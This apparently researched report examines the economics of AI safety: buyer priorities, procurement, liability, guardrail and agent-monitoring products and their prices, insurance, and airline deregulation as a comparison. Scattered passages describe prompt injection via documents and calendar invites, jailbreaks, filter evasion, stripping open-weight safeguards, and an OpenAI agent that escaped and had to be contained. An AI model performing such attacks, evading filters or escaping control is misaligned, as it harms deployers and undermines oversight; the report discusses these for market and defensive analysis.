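Some surveys don't offer safe behaviour as an answer. For *Proof Before Premium*, the software marketplace G2 asked 581 people what justifies spending on AI, and 64% chose efficiency, 31% a measurable return, and 5% better accuracy and quality. Reduced risk appears only as one example of a business result, alongside wider margins and protected revenue. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) asked finance professionals to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, as a way to start a discussion. Safe behaviour was not an option, though some respondents may have counted parts of it under accuracy or compliance. These results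 are therefore weak evidence that buyers don't care about it.

### What people would pay

No published experiment appears to have measured how much more companies would pay for a model that behaves more safely. The closest one is about consumers and privacy. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose six times between two hypothetical plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the conversations trained the model, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

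Zou estimated how much each feature raised a plan's appeal and compared that with the effect of price:

value of a feature = effect of the feature on appeal / effect of a $1 price cut on appeal

Zou estimated that a promise of no human review was worth $11.20 a month to people, the most of any feature. The estimate compares how much the promise and a $1 price cut each add to a plan's appeal. If the price cut added 0.1 and the promise added 1.12 (invented numbers), the promise would be worth $11.20. People valued such promises more for sensitive tasks. But they weren't spending real money, and the calculation leaves out the times they refused both plans.

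Zou also asked which assistants people trusted. Among those who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT. Of Claude's users, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, though they may also have chosen it because they already trusted it. Either way, Anthropic's reputation is weaker among potential customers than among existing users.

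Trust may help a developer profit by bringing in more customers, even if it doesn't let the developer charge each of them more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed about 2,400 people on what they would pay for AI agents. Each extra unit of trust in AI was associated with 45% higher odds of being willing to pay any one-time fee, but among those willing to pay, people who trusted AI more didn't offer significantly more. People with stronger privacy concerns did offer more.

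In a better experiment, the staff who choose a company's AI models would pick between offers that differ in price, ability, host and independent test results. One test could measure the share of hijacking attempts that succeed, since these mostly hurt the buyer and its customers. Another could measure the share of dangerous biology questions that the model answers, since these answers mostly endanger outsiders. Comparing how much buyers would pay to improve each result would show how willing they are to spend money to protect other people.

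The experiment should also involve real money. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a suitable method to value AI assistants. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each one. The researchers then picked an assistant at random and compared the bid with a price that the bid couldn't affect. In the instructions' example, Alice bids $3 for a model priced at $4, so she buys nothing. Bob bids $8 for one priced at $3, and pays $3. Bidding too high risks overpaying and bidding too low risks missing a bargain, so participants do best to bid what the subscription is worth to them. Researchers could offer companies a month's use of a model on the same terms.

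### Whether buyers would use a safety score

Buyers might not know how to use test results even if they had them. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market to test Akerlof's problem, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad. The 330 participants worked through tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants saw no information about the systems, some saw each system's accuracy, and one group saw both the accuracy and the data quality of each system.

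Accuracy scores alone helped people avoid poor systems enough to offset a doubling in their number. But even participants who saw both scores delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did about 20% worse than if they had delegated every decision.

Without any scores, participants used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when poor systems were common. In Akerlof's model, buyers pull back as quality falls. Real buyers may be slower to do so, which would keep careless sellers in business longer. But the scores in this experiment measured how well a system did the participant's own task. A score for harm to strangers would give a self-interested buyer much less reason to act.

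### How a company buys a model

Large companies often begin a purchase with a security questionnaire. TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic on Cost and Enterprise Risk* (2026) suggests asking which models a product uses, where the company's data goes, who operates the servers, which country's law governs the provider and how hard the model would be to replace. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, Assaf Morag of the security company Flare adds questions about how updates arrive and whether anyone can audit the model independently. Of all these questions, only the one about audits is likely to reveal dangerous behaviour. Both lists are advice from journalists and specialists, and a careful company may ask more.

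Sellers usually answer buyers' questions themselves. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines this practice in local government, where vendors complete factsheets about their own AI. Erlei and colleagues point out that sellers have a reason to reveal good results and hide bad ones. Outside grading can help, as when visible hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices. But public report cards in healthcare also led providers to select their patients by risk, and an AI developer could respond to a published safety score by training its model for that particular test.

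The buyer then chooses a host. TechRepublic rates direct use of a service in China as the riskiest option for data. An American host reduces that risk but may make the developer less directly accountable to the buyer. A company that runs the model itself can keep its data in its own systems if it isolates those systems properly. Oliver Simonnet of the security company CultureAI told ITPro that the company then also has to secure and maintain the model.

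Buyers of cheaper models may also recover less money when a model fails. Software contracts commonly limit what a seller owes to roughly the fees the customer paid over the past year. Suppose a company pays $500,000 a year for a closed model and a failure costs it $2m. It can recover at most 25% of the loss, or 2.5% if it has moved the same work to a host that charges $50,000. A company that downloads the weights may recover nothing. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under the MIT licence, which supplies the model "as is" and disclaims the developer's liability.

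Tsoy assumes the same of developers in general, because a developer doesn't fully control how deployers train and use its model. Free terms may not last either. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China report that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

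In its testing, Lindy mostly checked whether customers would still like its assistant. TechRepublic advises security teams to test the model's behaviour too, especially when an agent can change code or act on internal data. CAISI and Cisco have both tested closed models, so Morag goes too far in saying that independent testing of them is difficult or impossible. Still, an open-weight model lets a company test a fixed copy and then deploy that exact copy.

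Some buyers test for the opposite fault, a model that refuses too much. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used a Chinese open model to help contain an attack by an OpenAI agent that had escaped. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded from this that guardrails on frontier models can stop defenders from investigating an attack, so companies should keep a tested open-weight model in reserve.

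Finally, somebody approves the model for certain uses. TechRepublic recommends starting with high-volume work on data that isn't sensitive, with monitoring and an easy way to switch back to another model. This is sensible for data security, but the sensitivity of the data is a poor guide to how much harm the model's behaviour could do. A chatbot that tells the public which cleaning products are safe to mix handles no sensitive data, but a wrong answer could poison someone.

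### What passes to the deployer

The table shows who usually does each job under three arrangements. Contracts vary, and a buyer can pay another company to do some of the work.

| Job | Closed model from its developer | Open-weight model on a rented host | Open-weight model on the deployer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Developer | Developer, before release | Developer, before release; the deployer can add more |
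| Run filters | Developer; the deployer can add more | Host or deployer, if either chooses to | Deployer, if it chooses to |
| Monitor for misuse | Developer and deployer | Host and deployer | Deployer |
| Secure the servers | Developer or its cloud supplier | Host | Deployer |
| Replace a faulty version | Developer | Host, or the deployer by switching models | Deployer |
| Compensate the deployer for a failure | Developer, up to the contract's limit | Host, up to the contract's limit | Usually nobody |

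A company that saves money by running its own model may spend some of the savings on safety, but it will probably record that spending as ordinary computing and staff costs. It can also skip the filters and monitoring, since the model still works without them, and its customers may never notice.

### The House chairmen and Chinese models

Governments can add their own purchasing rules. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that their 12 recommendations also include systematic testing of Chinese models, an American programme to develop open-weight models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The recommendations are not yet binding.

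The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5bn programme to replace it. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies will always ignore security and safety for a lower initial cost. The checks that buyers describe suggest this is an overstatement for data security, but it may be more accurate for harm to outsiders.

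Banning models by country of origin would be a crude way to get safer behaviour. In Cisco's 2025 test, jailbreaks worked almost as often against Meta's Llama as against DeepSeek R1, so a contractor that replaced R1 with Llama would comply with the ban but be hardly any safer from jailbreaks. The ban might do more to address worries specific to China, such as hidden behaviour or a future cut-off of supply. It would also be hard to enforce, because people can download a model, adapt it and rename it before it reaches a contractor.

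Purchasing rules for American contractors wouldn't stop criminals from misusing AI models either. The committees report that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite public reports that a hacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026.

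American organisations often don't have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini can be about as cheap to use as DeepSeek V4 Pro. But GPT-5.4 mini is a closed model, so it doesn't suit buyers that want to run and modify a model themselves.

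### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A developer can also lose contracts because of its restrictions. Anthropic signed a $200m contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude to wage lethal autonomous warfare or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to accept the wording on 26 February, a day before his deadline.

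On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed about them. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a California judge ruled in August that one designation was "unlawful retaliation".

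In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the department's decision to label Anthropic a risk under a law that covers the danger of somebody manipulating a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and its restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress hadn't aimed the law at a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

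The contract was worth little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has a reason to give a high figure in a lawsuit, and its total revenue still grew twelvefold in a year. Losses could spread because the Pentagon's contractors also buy AI, and lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. A smaller developer that depended on government work might have given in.

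Both sides called their position the safer one. The majority worried that an overly restricted model could shut down during a military operation. Anthropic says AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. For a buyer like the Pentagon, a safe model is one that does what its user orders, so a developer's extra restrictions make the product worse.

Open weights would address only part of the Pentagon's objection. A developer can't alter a copy that runs on the buyer's servers, but the court noted that the department also needs new versions, and each would come with whatever limits its developer had trained into it.

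Price played little part in the dispute, and few private buyers have the Pentagon's needs or its power to blacklist a supplier. The outcome is also unsettled. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case.

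## Deals and prices in the market for add-on safety products

Since August 2024, security companies have agreed to pay about $4bn for startups that test, filter or monitor AI. A company that moves from Claude to a cheap model can use these startups' products to replace some of the protection it gave up. But sellers mostly attribute the demand to AI agents, which need monitoring whichever model they run on. Cloud companies also sell simple filters for very little or give them away.

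### What the products do

Some software tests an AI product by attacking it before criminals can. Promptfoo, a widely used tool, takes an engineer's short description of the product, then writes attacks, sends them and suggests repairs. Sacra, an investment research company, counts 134 sets of attacks in Promptfoo, aimed at faults such as leaking personal data or misusing tools. Promptfoo can test the finished product as well as the bare model, so it might discover that a malicious document in a company's files overrides the assistant's instructions. But testing doesn't fix the faults it finds, and its results go out of date. Kerravala (2026) points out in *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation* that an agent may behave differently tomorrow because somebody has updated its model or connected a new tool.

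A guardrail runs while customers use the product. Fiddler AI's filters add less than 80 milliseconds to each request they check, according to Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*. A guardrail can stop an insult or a stolen card number from reaching a customer, but it doesn't change the model's own tendencies. If somebody words a request for malware so that the filter misses it, a model with weak safety training will still write the malware. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* describes a guardrail that screens for dangerous topics, among other things, but its suggested uses mostly protect the deployer from leaked data, wrong statements about its policies and offensive answers that damage its brand.

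Agent monitors check actions as well as words. Zenity's software finds the agents in a company's network, records which tools and data each can reach, and compares every action with the company's rules (Deutscher, 2026, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*). It might flag an agent that can change a database it only needs to read. Removing that permission protects the database however the model behaves, so this product probably comes closest of all these to making up for a badly behaved model.

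Some attacks use only permissions that the agent needs. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) gives an example from F5's product chief, Kunal Anand, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invitation and the agent exposes files it is permitted to open. To catch this, a monitor needs information about the agent's purpose. Monitoring also does little about harmful text, such as dangerous medical advice.

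File scanners check a downloaded model before anyone runs it. Promptfoo's ModelAudit reads more than 42 file formats and looks for known flaws and for code that could run when the file loads. It can detect malicious software packed in with the weights, but not whether the weights themselves produce harmful behaviour.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how a company manages its AI, so a certified company's chatbot can still give dangerous answers. The American startup AIUC instead certifies individual AI agents against its own standard, which requires repeated technical tests. It also arranges insurance for those agents.

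Insurance pays for some of the damage when the other measures fail. It makes AI safer only if the insurer requires precautions or charges careless customers more.

### Who is buying the startups

The table lists the main deals. Prices for 2024 and 2025 come from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*. Later prices come from Deutscher's reporting, including *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M* (2026) for the Entro deal. Several of the prices are estimates or press reports rather than figures from the companies.

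| Date announced | Buyer | Startup | Main use | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Testing and guardrails | About $500m |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Testing and file scanning | $650m |
| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | Finding risks in companies' AI use | About $105m |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitoring staff's AI use | About $250m |
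| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | Controlling companies' AI use | $300m–350m |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Guardrails | $180m |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Guardrails | About $300m |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Detecting attacks on AI | $260m |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Testing | Undisclosed |
| June 2026 | SailPoint | Entro | Agent security | $200m |
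| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | Testing and guardrails | $495m together |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | Agent monitoring | About $700m |

These prices are evidence of what buyers expect, but only weak evidence of what deployers spend today. F5 is paying 35 times the $20m in revenue it expects Zenity to add this financial year. F5 will own Zenity for only part of the year, but even if a full year brought in twice as much, the price would be 17.5 times revenue. F5 also cut its profit forecast because of the cost of combining the two companies' products. Forrester thinks buyers wanted scarce experts and a quick way into the market, and above all didn't want to be the only big security company with nothing to say about AI.

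The startups' sale prices have exceeded their earlier valuations. SecurityWeek cites an estimated price of $650m to $700m for Protect AI, which investors had valued at $400m in August 2024. Zenity's price is $200m above its last valuation. Investors had put $125m into Zenity only four months before the sale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding to build the security layer* (2026).

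Who buys a startup affects whether its product stays on the market. CrowdStrike and F5 don't develop leading AI models, so after they buy a testing company, customers can still get its product separately from the model. Forrester expects customers to get these tools inside security software they already use. However, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI is building Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for managing agents. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* that Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, which uses hardware to protect sensitive data while an AI system works on it.

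A deployer can also buy a supplier. In September 2026 the legal software company Harvey bought Guardrails AI, which had created the first open-source guardrails, and moved its team into Harvey's engineering group, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Harvey. This may benefit Harvey's customers, but other companies have lost a potential independent supplier.

New companies are replacing some of those that have been sold. Neo Security, which sells controls for companies' agents, raised $100m in July (SiliconANGLE, *Neo Security bags $100M to build the secure control layer*, 2026). In September, AIR Security announced $50m of funding for a firewall that checks agents' plug-ins for malicious instructions (Townsend, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, 2026). Rein Security raised $25m in October (Wheatley, *Rein Security raises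 $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*, 2026). Noma was still among the startups in an assessment by the research company Gartner, which Noma announced in September (Noma Security, *Noma Named a Market Shaper in Gartner® Emerging Market Quadrant*, 2026).

Older security startups, which have more money, are also entering the market. Cyera, which specialises in protecting data, raised another $400m in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Cyera raises $400M more amid AI agent security push*). Obsidian, which protects software that companies rent online, reached a valuation of $1.1bn in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Obsidian Security hits a $1.1bn valuation as AI reshapes the threat*). Only part of this money is for AI safety, even broadly defined.

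### Did cheap models create the demand?

The market for add-on safety products existed before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so low-cost models did not create it. The investment firm Paladin led a $13m funding round for CalypsoAI in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and Cisco had already bought Robust Intelligence when R1 came out. Most of the deals came after R1, but agents spread over the same period, so it is unclear from the dates alone whether low-cost models or agents were responsible.

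Sellers attribute demand more to AI agents than to cheap models. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, says every organisation is deploying ready-made agents or developing its own. Proofpoint, another security company, bought the startup Acuvity to help customers see and control their agents, according to CRN's *Proofpoint Expands AI Security Offerings With Acuvity Acquisition*. Stanciuc also attributes Obsidian's growth to demand for securing agents. Sellers benefit from any explanation that attracts investors, but they have no obvious reason to hide a link with cheap models, because warning customers that their new model has weak safeguards would be a good sales pitch.

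New rules probably added some demand. Sacra expected the EU's AI Act to push companies into buying tests and keeping records before the Act's main deadline in August 2026. Anaconda, which distributes open-source software for data science, bought Enkrypt AI that month partly for its compliance tools, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). But the EU had just postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July. The largest deal in the table came after the postponement, so the deadline can't have been the main reason for the market's growth.

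Ordinary security concerns and a general wave of mergers also explain some of the deals. In November CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, a network security company, for $43.9bn, about 11 times the combined price of all the deals in the table. Google paid $32bn for Wiz, which protects cloud systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Given this wave of mergers, security companies would probably have bought some AI startups even if every customer had stayed with Claude.

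There is little direct evidence of sales to users of open-weight models. Of the products described here, only file scanning depends on customers using these models, since a customer who rents a closed model has no file to scan. Promptfoo released its scanner as free open-source software in March 2026, so even this product may earn little by itself. Harvey is the only buyer in these deals known to have built a model on a cheap Chinese one, Kimi K3, but Latham & Watkins's announcement doesn't connect that with the purchase of Guardrails AI. No seller appears to publish sales figures broken down by the model its customers use.

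Cheap models could still have increased demand for safety products indirectly, since lower prices let companies run more agents, which need more monitoring. To separate this from a direct effect, a security company could compare customers that switched to an open-weight model with similar customers that kept a closed one and ran just as many agents. If those that switched bought more filters and tests, the weaker safeguards of cheap models would be a likely reason.

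### What a guardrail costs next to the model

A guardrail's price doesn't depend on the price of the model it checks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists a price of $0.15 per 1,000 blocks of text for its content filter, with up to 1,000 characters in a block. Microsoft charges $0.38 for the same amount, according to Turbo360, which sells software for managing cloud bills. Google charges $0.10 per million tokens. A request with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output has about 10,000 characters, at roughly four characters per token, so checking all of it would cost about $0.0015 with AWS, $0.0038 with Microsoft and $0.00025 with Google.

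Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the frontier model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Amazon charges $0.62 and $1.85 for DeepSeek v3.2, and $0.07 and $0.40 for GLM 4.7 Flash, a small Z.ai model for simple work. The table gives the cost of 1,000 requests and the guardrail's share of the combined bill.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | DeepSeek v3.2 | GLM 4.7 Flash |
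|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 1,000 requests | $36.00 | $2.17 | $0.34 |
| Share for Google's guardrail ($0.25) | 0.7% | 10% | 42% |
| Share for Amazon's content filter ($1.50) | 4% | 41% | 82% |
| Share for Microsoft's filter ($3.80) | 10% | 64% | 92% |

Microsoft's filter costs more than DeepSeek's model, and Amazon's costs more than four times as much as GLM 4.7 Flash. Filters would also become more expensive relative to frontier abilities as those abilities got cheaper. If the price of Fable 5.2's abilities fell fivefold a year, the slower end of the range that Epoch AI considers usual, and Amazon's fee didn't change, the filter's share of the combined cost would rise from 4% to 17% after one year and 51% after two.

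Fees for safety checks do fall, but in occasional steps. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024), AWS announced an 80% cut in the price of its content filter, to $0.15, which it still charged in August 2026. Microsoft charges about half its launch price of $0.75, which Zarfati (2023) reported in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*.

Agents can make the problem worse. Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 rereads 50,000 tokens of history, reads 500 new ones and writes 500. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text the model has already processed, so the step costs about $0.034. Amazon's price list has no such discount for its filter. Checking everything again would add about $0.031, nearly doubling the bill even on a frontier model. Checking only the 1,000 new tokens would add $0.0006, but the filter might then miss an attack spread over several messages.

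A filter can be worth buying even when it takes up a large share of the computing bill. A deployer with a million requests a day would save about $33,800 a day by moving from Fable 5.2 to DeepSeek v3.2, and would spend $1,500 of that on Amazon's filter. A cheaper model doesn't reduce the harm a filter prevents, so a sensible buyer would compare the fee with that harm. But once a deployer's rivals use the same cheap model without a filter, the filter makes its computing bill about 69% higher than theirs. A company that competes on price would notice the difference, especially if most of the filter's benefit went to outsiders.

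Testing is less exposed to this because its cost doesn't rise with every request. Superagent, an independent seller, charges $499 a month for 500 credits, enough for one report from a simulated attack. Weekly reports would cost about $71 a day, or 3% of the bill for a million daily requests to DeepSeek v3.2. Superagent's guardrail uses one credit, or about $1, for each item it checks. That is 28 times the cost of an entire request to Fable 5.2, so the guardrail makes sense only for selected items. Superagent also rents out a security model for about five cents per million input tokens, so most of the guardrail's price presumably doesn't go toward computing.

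### Free and bundled guardrails

Independent sellers also compete with free products. Google checks the first 2m tokens a month free, enough for 800 requests like the one in the example. Microsoft's *Content Safety* lists a free allowance of 5,000 blocks of text a month, enough for 500 such requests. These allowances suit a trial or a very small business, but Google also includes its guardrail in subscriptions that large companies buy for other reasons. One of these, a security subscription, covers 3bn tokens a month, enough for 1.2m such requests.

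Google has turned on basic AI protection by default, at no charge, for eligible cloud customers, according to Google Cloud's *Raising the security baseline*. The protection includes reports of guardrail violations and four basic checks of a customer's AI set-up. This could matter more than a price cut, because customers get some protection without deciding to buy it.

Developers also give away tools. Sacra names Garak, a testing tool maintained by the chip company NVIDIA, and Meta's LlamaFirewall, which filters agents' inputs and outputs. OpenAI lets anyone download gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies text according to rules the deployer writes. A company without its own servers can use the smaller version through Amazon for $0.07 per million input tokens. Processing 1,000 of the example requests would cost about $0.18, plus a small amount for the rules and the model's output.

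NVIDIA and Meta can afford to give away safety tools because they earn their money elsewhere, just as Google can afford to sell cheap models. Sacra expects free tools to push independent sellers towards products that companies will still pay for, such as shared dashboards, compliance reports and frequent updates. Promptfoo already had a similar business model before OpenAI bought it. Engineers could use its basic tool for free, with a limit of 10,000 test attacks a month, and large companies paid for more attacks and for features that helped teams work together.

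Free guardrails may therefore increase protection while shrinking the market. If every deployer used one, spending on add-on products could be close to zero, yet customers would be safer than if a few companies bought expensive products. Deal prices and sales figures would not measure this added protection.

Google's guardrail also works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including ones that run on another company's cloud. A deployer can therefore change models and keep the same guardrail, which removes one reason to stay with an expensive developer.

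### When a developer owns the tester

OpenAI is buying Promptfoo, whose testing tools were useful partly because the company had no stake in which model did best. Promptfoo says a quarter of the Fortune 500 use its tools, and many of them presumably do so to compare models from different developers. Sacra thinks companies that use several models may see Promptfoo as biased towards OpenAI and switch to neutral sellers, even if it can test other models as well as before.

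OpenAI could gain from this without falsifying any results. It could add new attacks sooner when they target faults it has already fixed in its own models, or delay support for rivals' new models. It might also learn where competitors' models are weak. A low-cost developer has particular reason to worry, because poor results on a widely used test would help OpenAI justify a higher price.

The free tool limits how far such bias could go. Its code is open, so outsiders can inspect it or maintain their own version, and a company can save a set of tests and rerun it on any model. But Sacra points out that trained models write the attacks, and these models are harder to inspect than ordinary code. OpenAI also had an incentive to keep Promptfoo credible, since it was buying a business that had raised more than $23m and was reportedly valued at $86m, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire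 AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. But that sum is small for OpenAI, so the incentive may be weak.

Security companies have a different conflict of interest. CrowdStrike earns more if its tests find faults that its own guardrails can block, so it has a reason to exaggerate them. Sacra suggests Protect AI and SPLX, among others, as neutral sellers. Palo Alto Networks owns Protect AI. Zscaler bought SPLX in November 2025, and SPLX will pass to CrowdStrike if that merger goes through. Both are neutral between models, but their owners sell protection. A buyer could run tests from two sellers with opposite interests and look closely wherever the results differ.

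Government testers such as CAISI don't sell models or filters, though they can have national loyalties. They also examine dangers to third parties that few commercial customers would pay to have tested.

### Insurance and the choice of model

Some insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A deployer whose insurer adopts them may have to pay for harm that its old policy would have covered.

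Insurers fear many claims at once more than one large claim. If thousands of companies use the same model, a single fault could harm customers of all of them. Companies run their own copies of low-cost open-weight models, so a developer can't break every copy with one bad update. But a new way to hijack the model will work on every copy until each company protects its own.

Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. The German insurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbots' errors through a startup called Armilla, which assesses the customer's AI before offering a policy. The policy pays when the AI performs worse than it did at the start. In an example from the *Financial Times*, a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might qualify. A cheap model that was right 85% of the time from the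 start would not, so this kind of cover depends more on a model's stability than on its quality. A deployer that runs a fixed copy of an open-weight model might be a better risk under such a policy than one whose supplier keeps changing the model.

Insurers like these look at how a particular system performs, so premiums can depend on the model. But no insurer appears to publish rates by model, so it is impossible to say whether a company that uses DeepSeek pays more than one that uses Claude.

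Even a large difference in premiums might not change which AI models companies buy. Suppose an insurer expects one $1m claim a year from every 100 customers, and so must charge each at least $10,000. If a cheap model made claims three times as likely, the premium would rise to at least $30,000. A company that could cut its AI bill from $500,000 to $50,000 by switching to that model would still do so. The premium would matter more in fields such as medicine, where one mistake can cost far more than a year's use of the model.

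Unlike most of the other products, liability insurance can also cover harm to outsiders, but only when a court could make the policyholder pay. A catastrophe would exceed the policy's limits. An insurer has little reason to charge a company more for using a model that could help a stranger make a biological weapon, since nobody is likely to trace the weapon back to that company's copy.

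## Airlines and generic drugs: what price competition did to safety

Capable AI has not been cheap for long enough to show how years of falling prices affect safety. American airlines and generic drug makers have competed hard on price for decades, and researchers have records of accidents and injuries for both. Flying became much safer after fares fell. US regulators found that the generic drug market gave manufacturers little reason to invest in quality, and disputed evidence suggests that this harmed patients.

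### Flying after 1978

Until 1978 the US government suppressed price competition between airlines and restricted which routes they could enter or leave. After it lifted these controls, average fares fell and discount tickets spread. Critics expected airlines to cut corners on safety. McKenzie, in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, quotes an attorney who was still arguing in 1990 that intense price competition had made airlines less safe.

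The accident record doesn't support the claim that deregulation made airlines less safe. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviewed the research and found that accidents per million flights fell 54% between the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after, roughly in line with the earlier trend. The rate of accidents caused by equipment failure, which should have risen if airlines had neglected maintenance, fell 71% among established airlines.

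Airlines saved on some maintenance. A study of 42 jet engines at seven airlines, which Rose cites, found that engines went longer between repair shop visits after deregulation but were no more likely to shut down. A company can therefore spend less on a safety measure without becoming less safe, so a cut in an AI developer's safety budget wouldn't prove that its models had become more dangerous.

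The evidence on whether new airlines were less safe is mixed. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established jet airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new airlines. The risk on the new airlines was about 14 times as high, but that estimate is based on only three fatal accidents, and 16 of the 19 had none. Most studies of all accidents, fatal or not, found new airlines no worse than established ones, and one found that new airlines had about half as many accidents per flight, other things equal.

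Worldwide, the risk of death per airline boarding kept falling, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT figures republished by 24/7 Space News.

### Less profitable airlines had more accidents

An industry can become safer overall while financial pressure makes some of its companies less safe than they would otherwise be. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for this effect in the records of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. The statistical model was

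expected accidents = number of flights × e^(b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

where the operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, and b measures how strongly accidents depend on it. The other factors include the length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of foreign flights and the year. Using the previous year's margin prevents the cost of a crash from appearing as its cause.

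Rose estimated b at −0.97. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher could expect 7.4% fewer accidents the next year, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. That estimate is imprecise, so on its own it is only weak evidence of an effect. But when Rose compared each airline's more profitable years with its less profitable ones, the effect was larger and clearer. This counts against the idea that profit and safety are linked only because some managers are good at both.

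The effect also seemed to depend on an airline's size. The table shows the effect of a 5-point fall in the margin, based on Rose's estimates from comparing each airline with itself over time. Incidents are hazardous events that do not result in an accident, and Rose had data on them only for 1981–86.

| Airlines in the sample | Change in accidents | Change in reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 15 small (under 75,000 flights a year) | +15% | +23% |
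| 14 medium | +9% | +15% |
| 6 large (over 225,000 flights a year) | +3%, could be chance | −4% |

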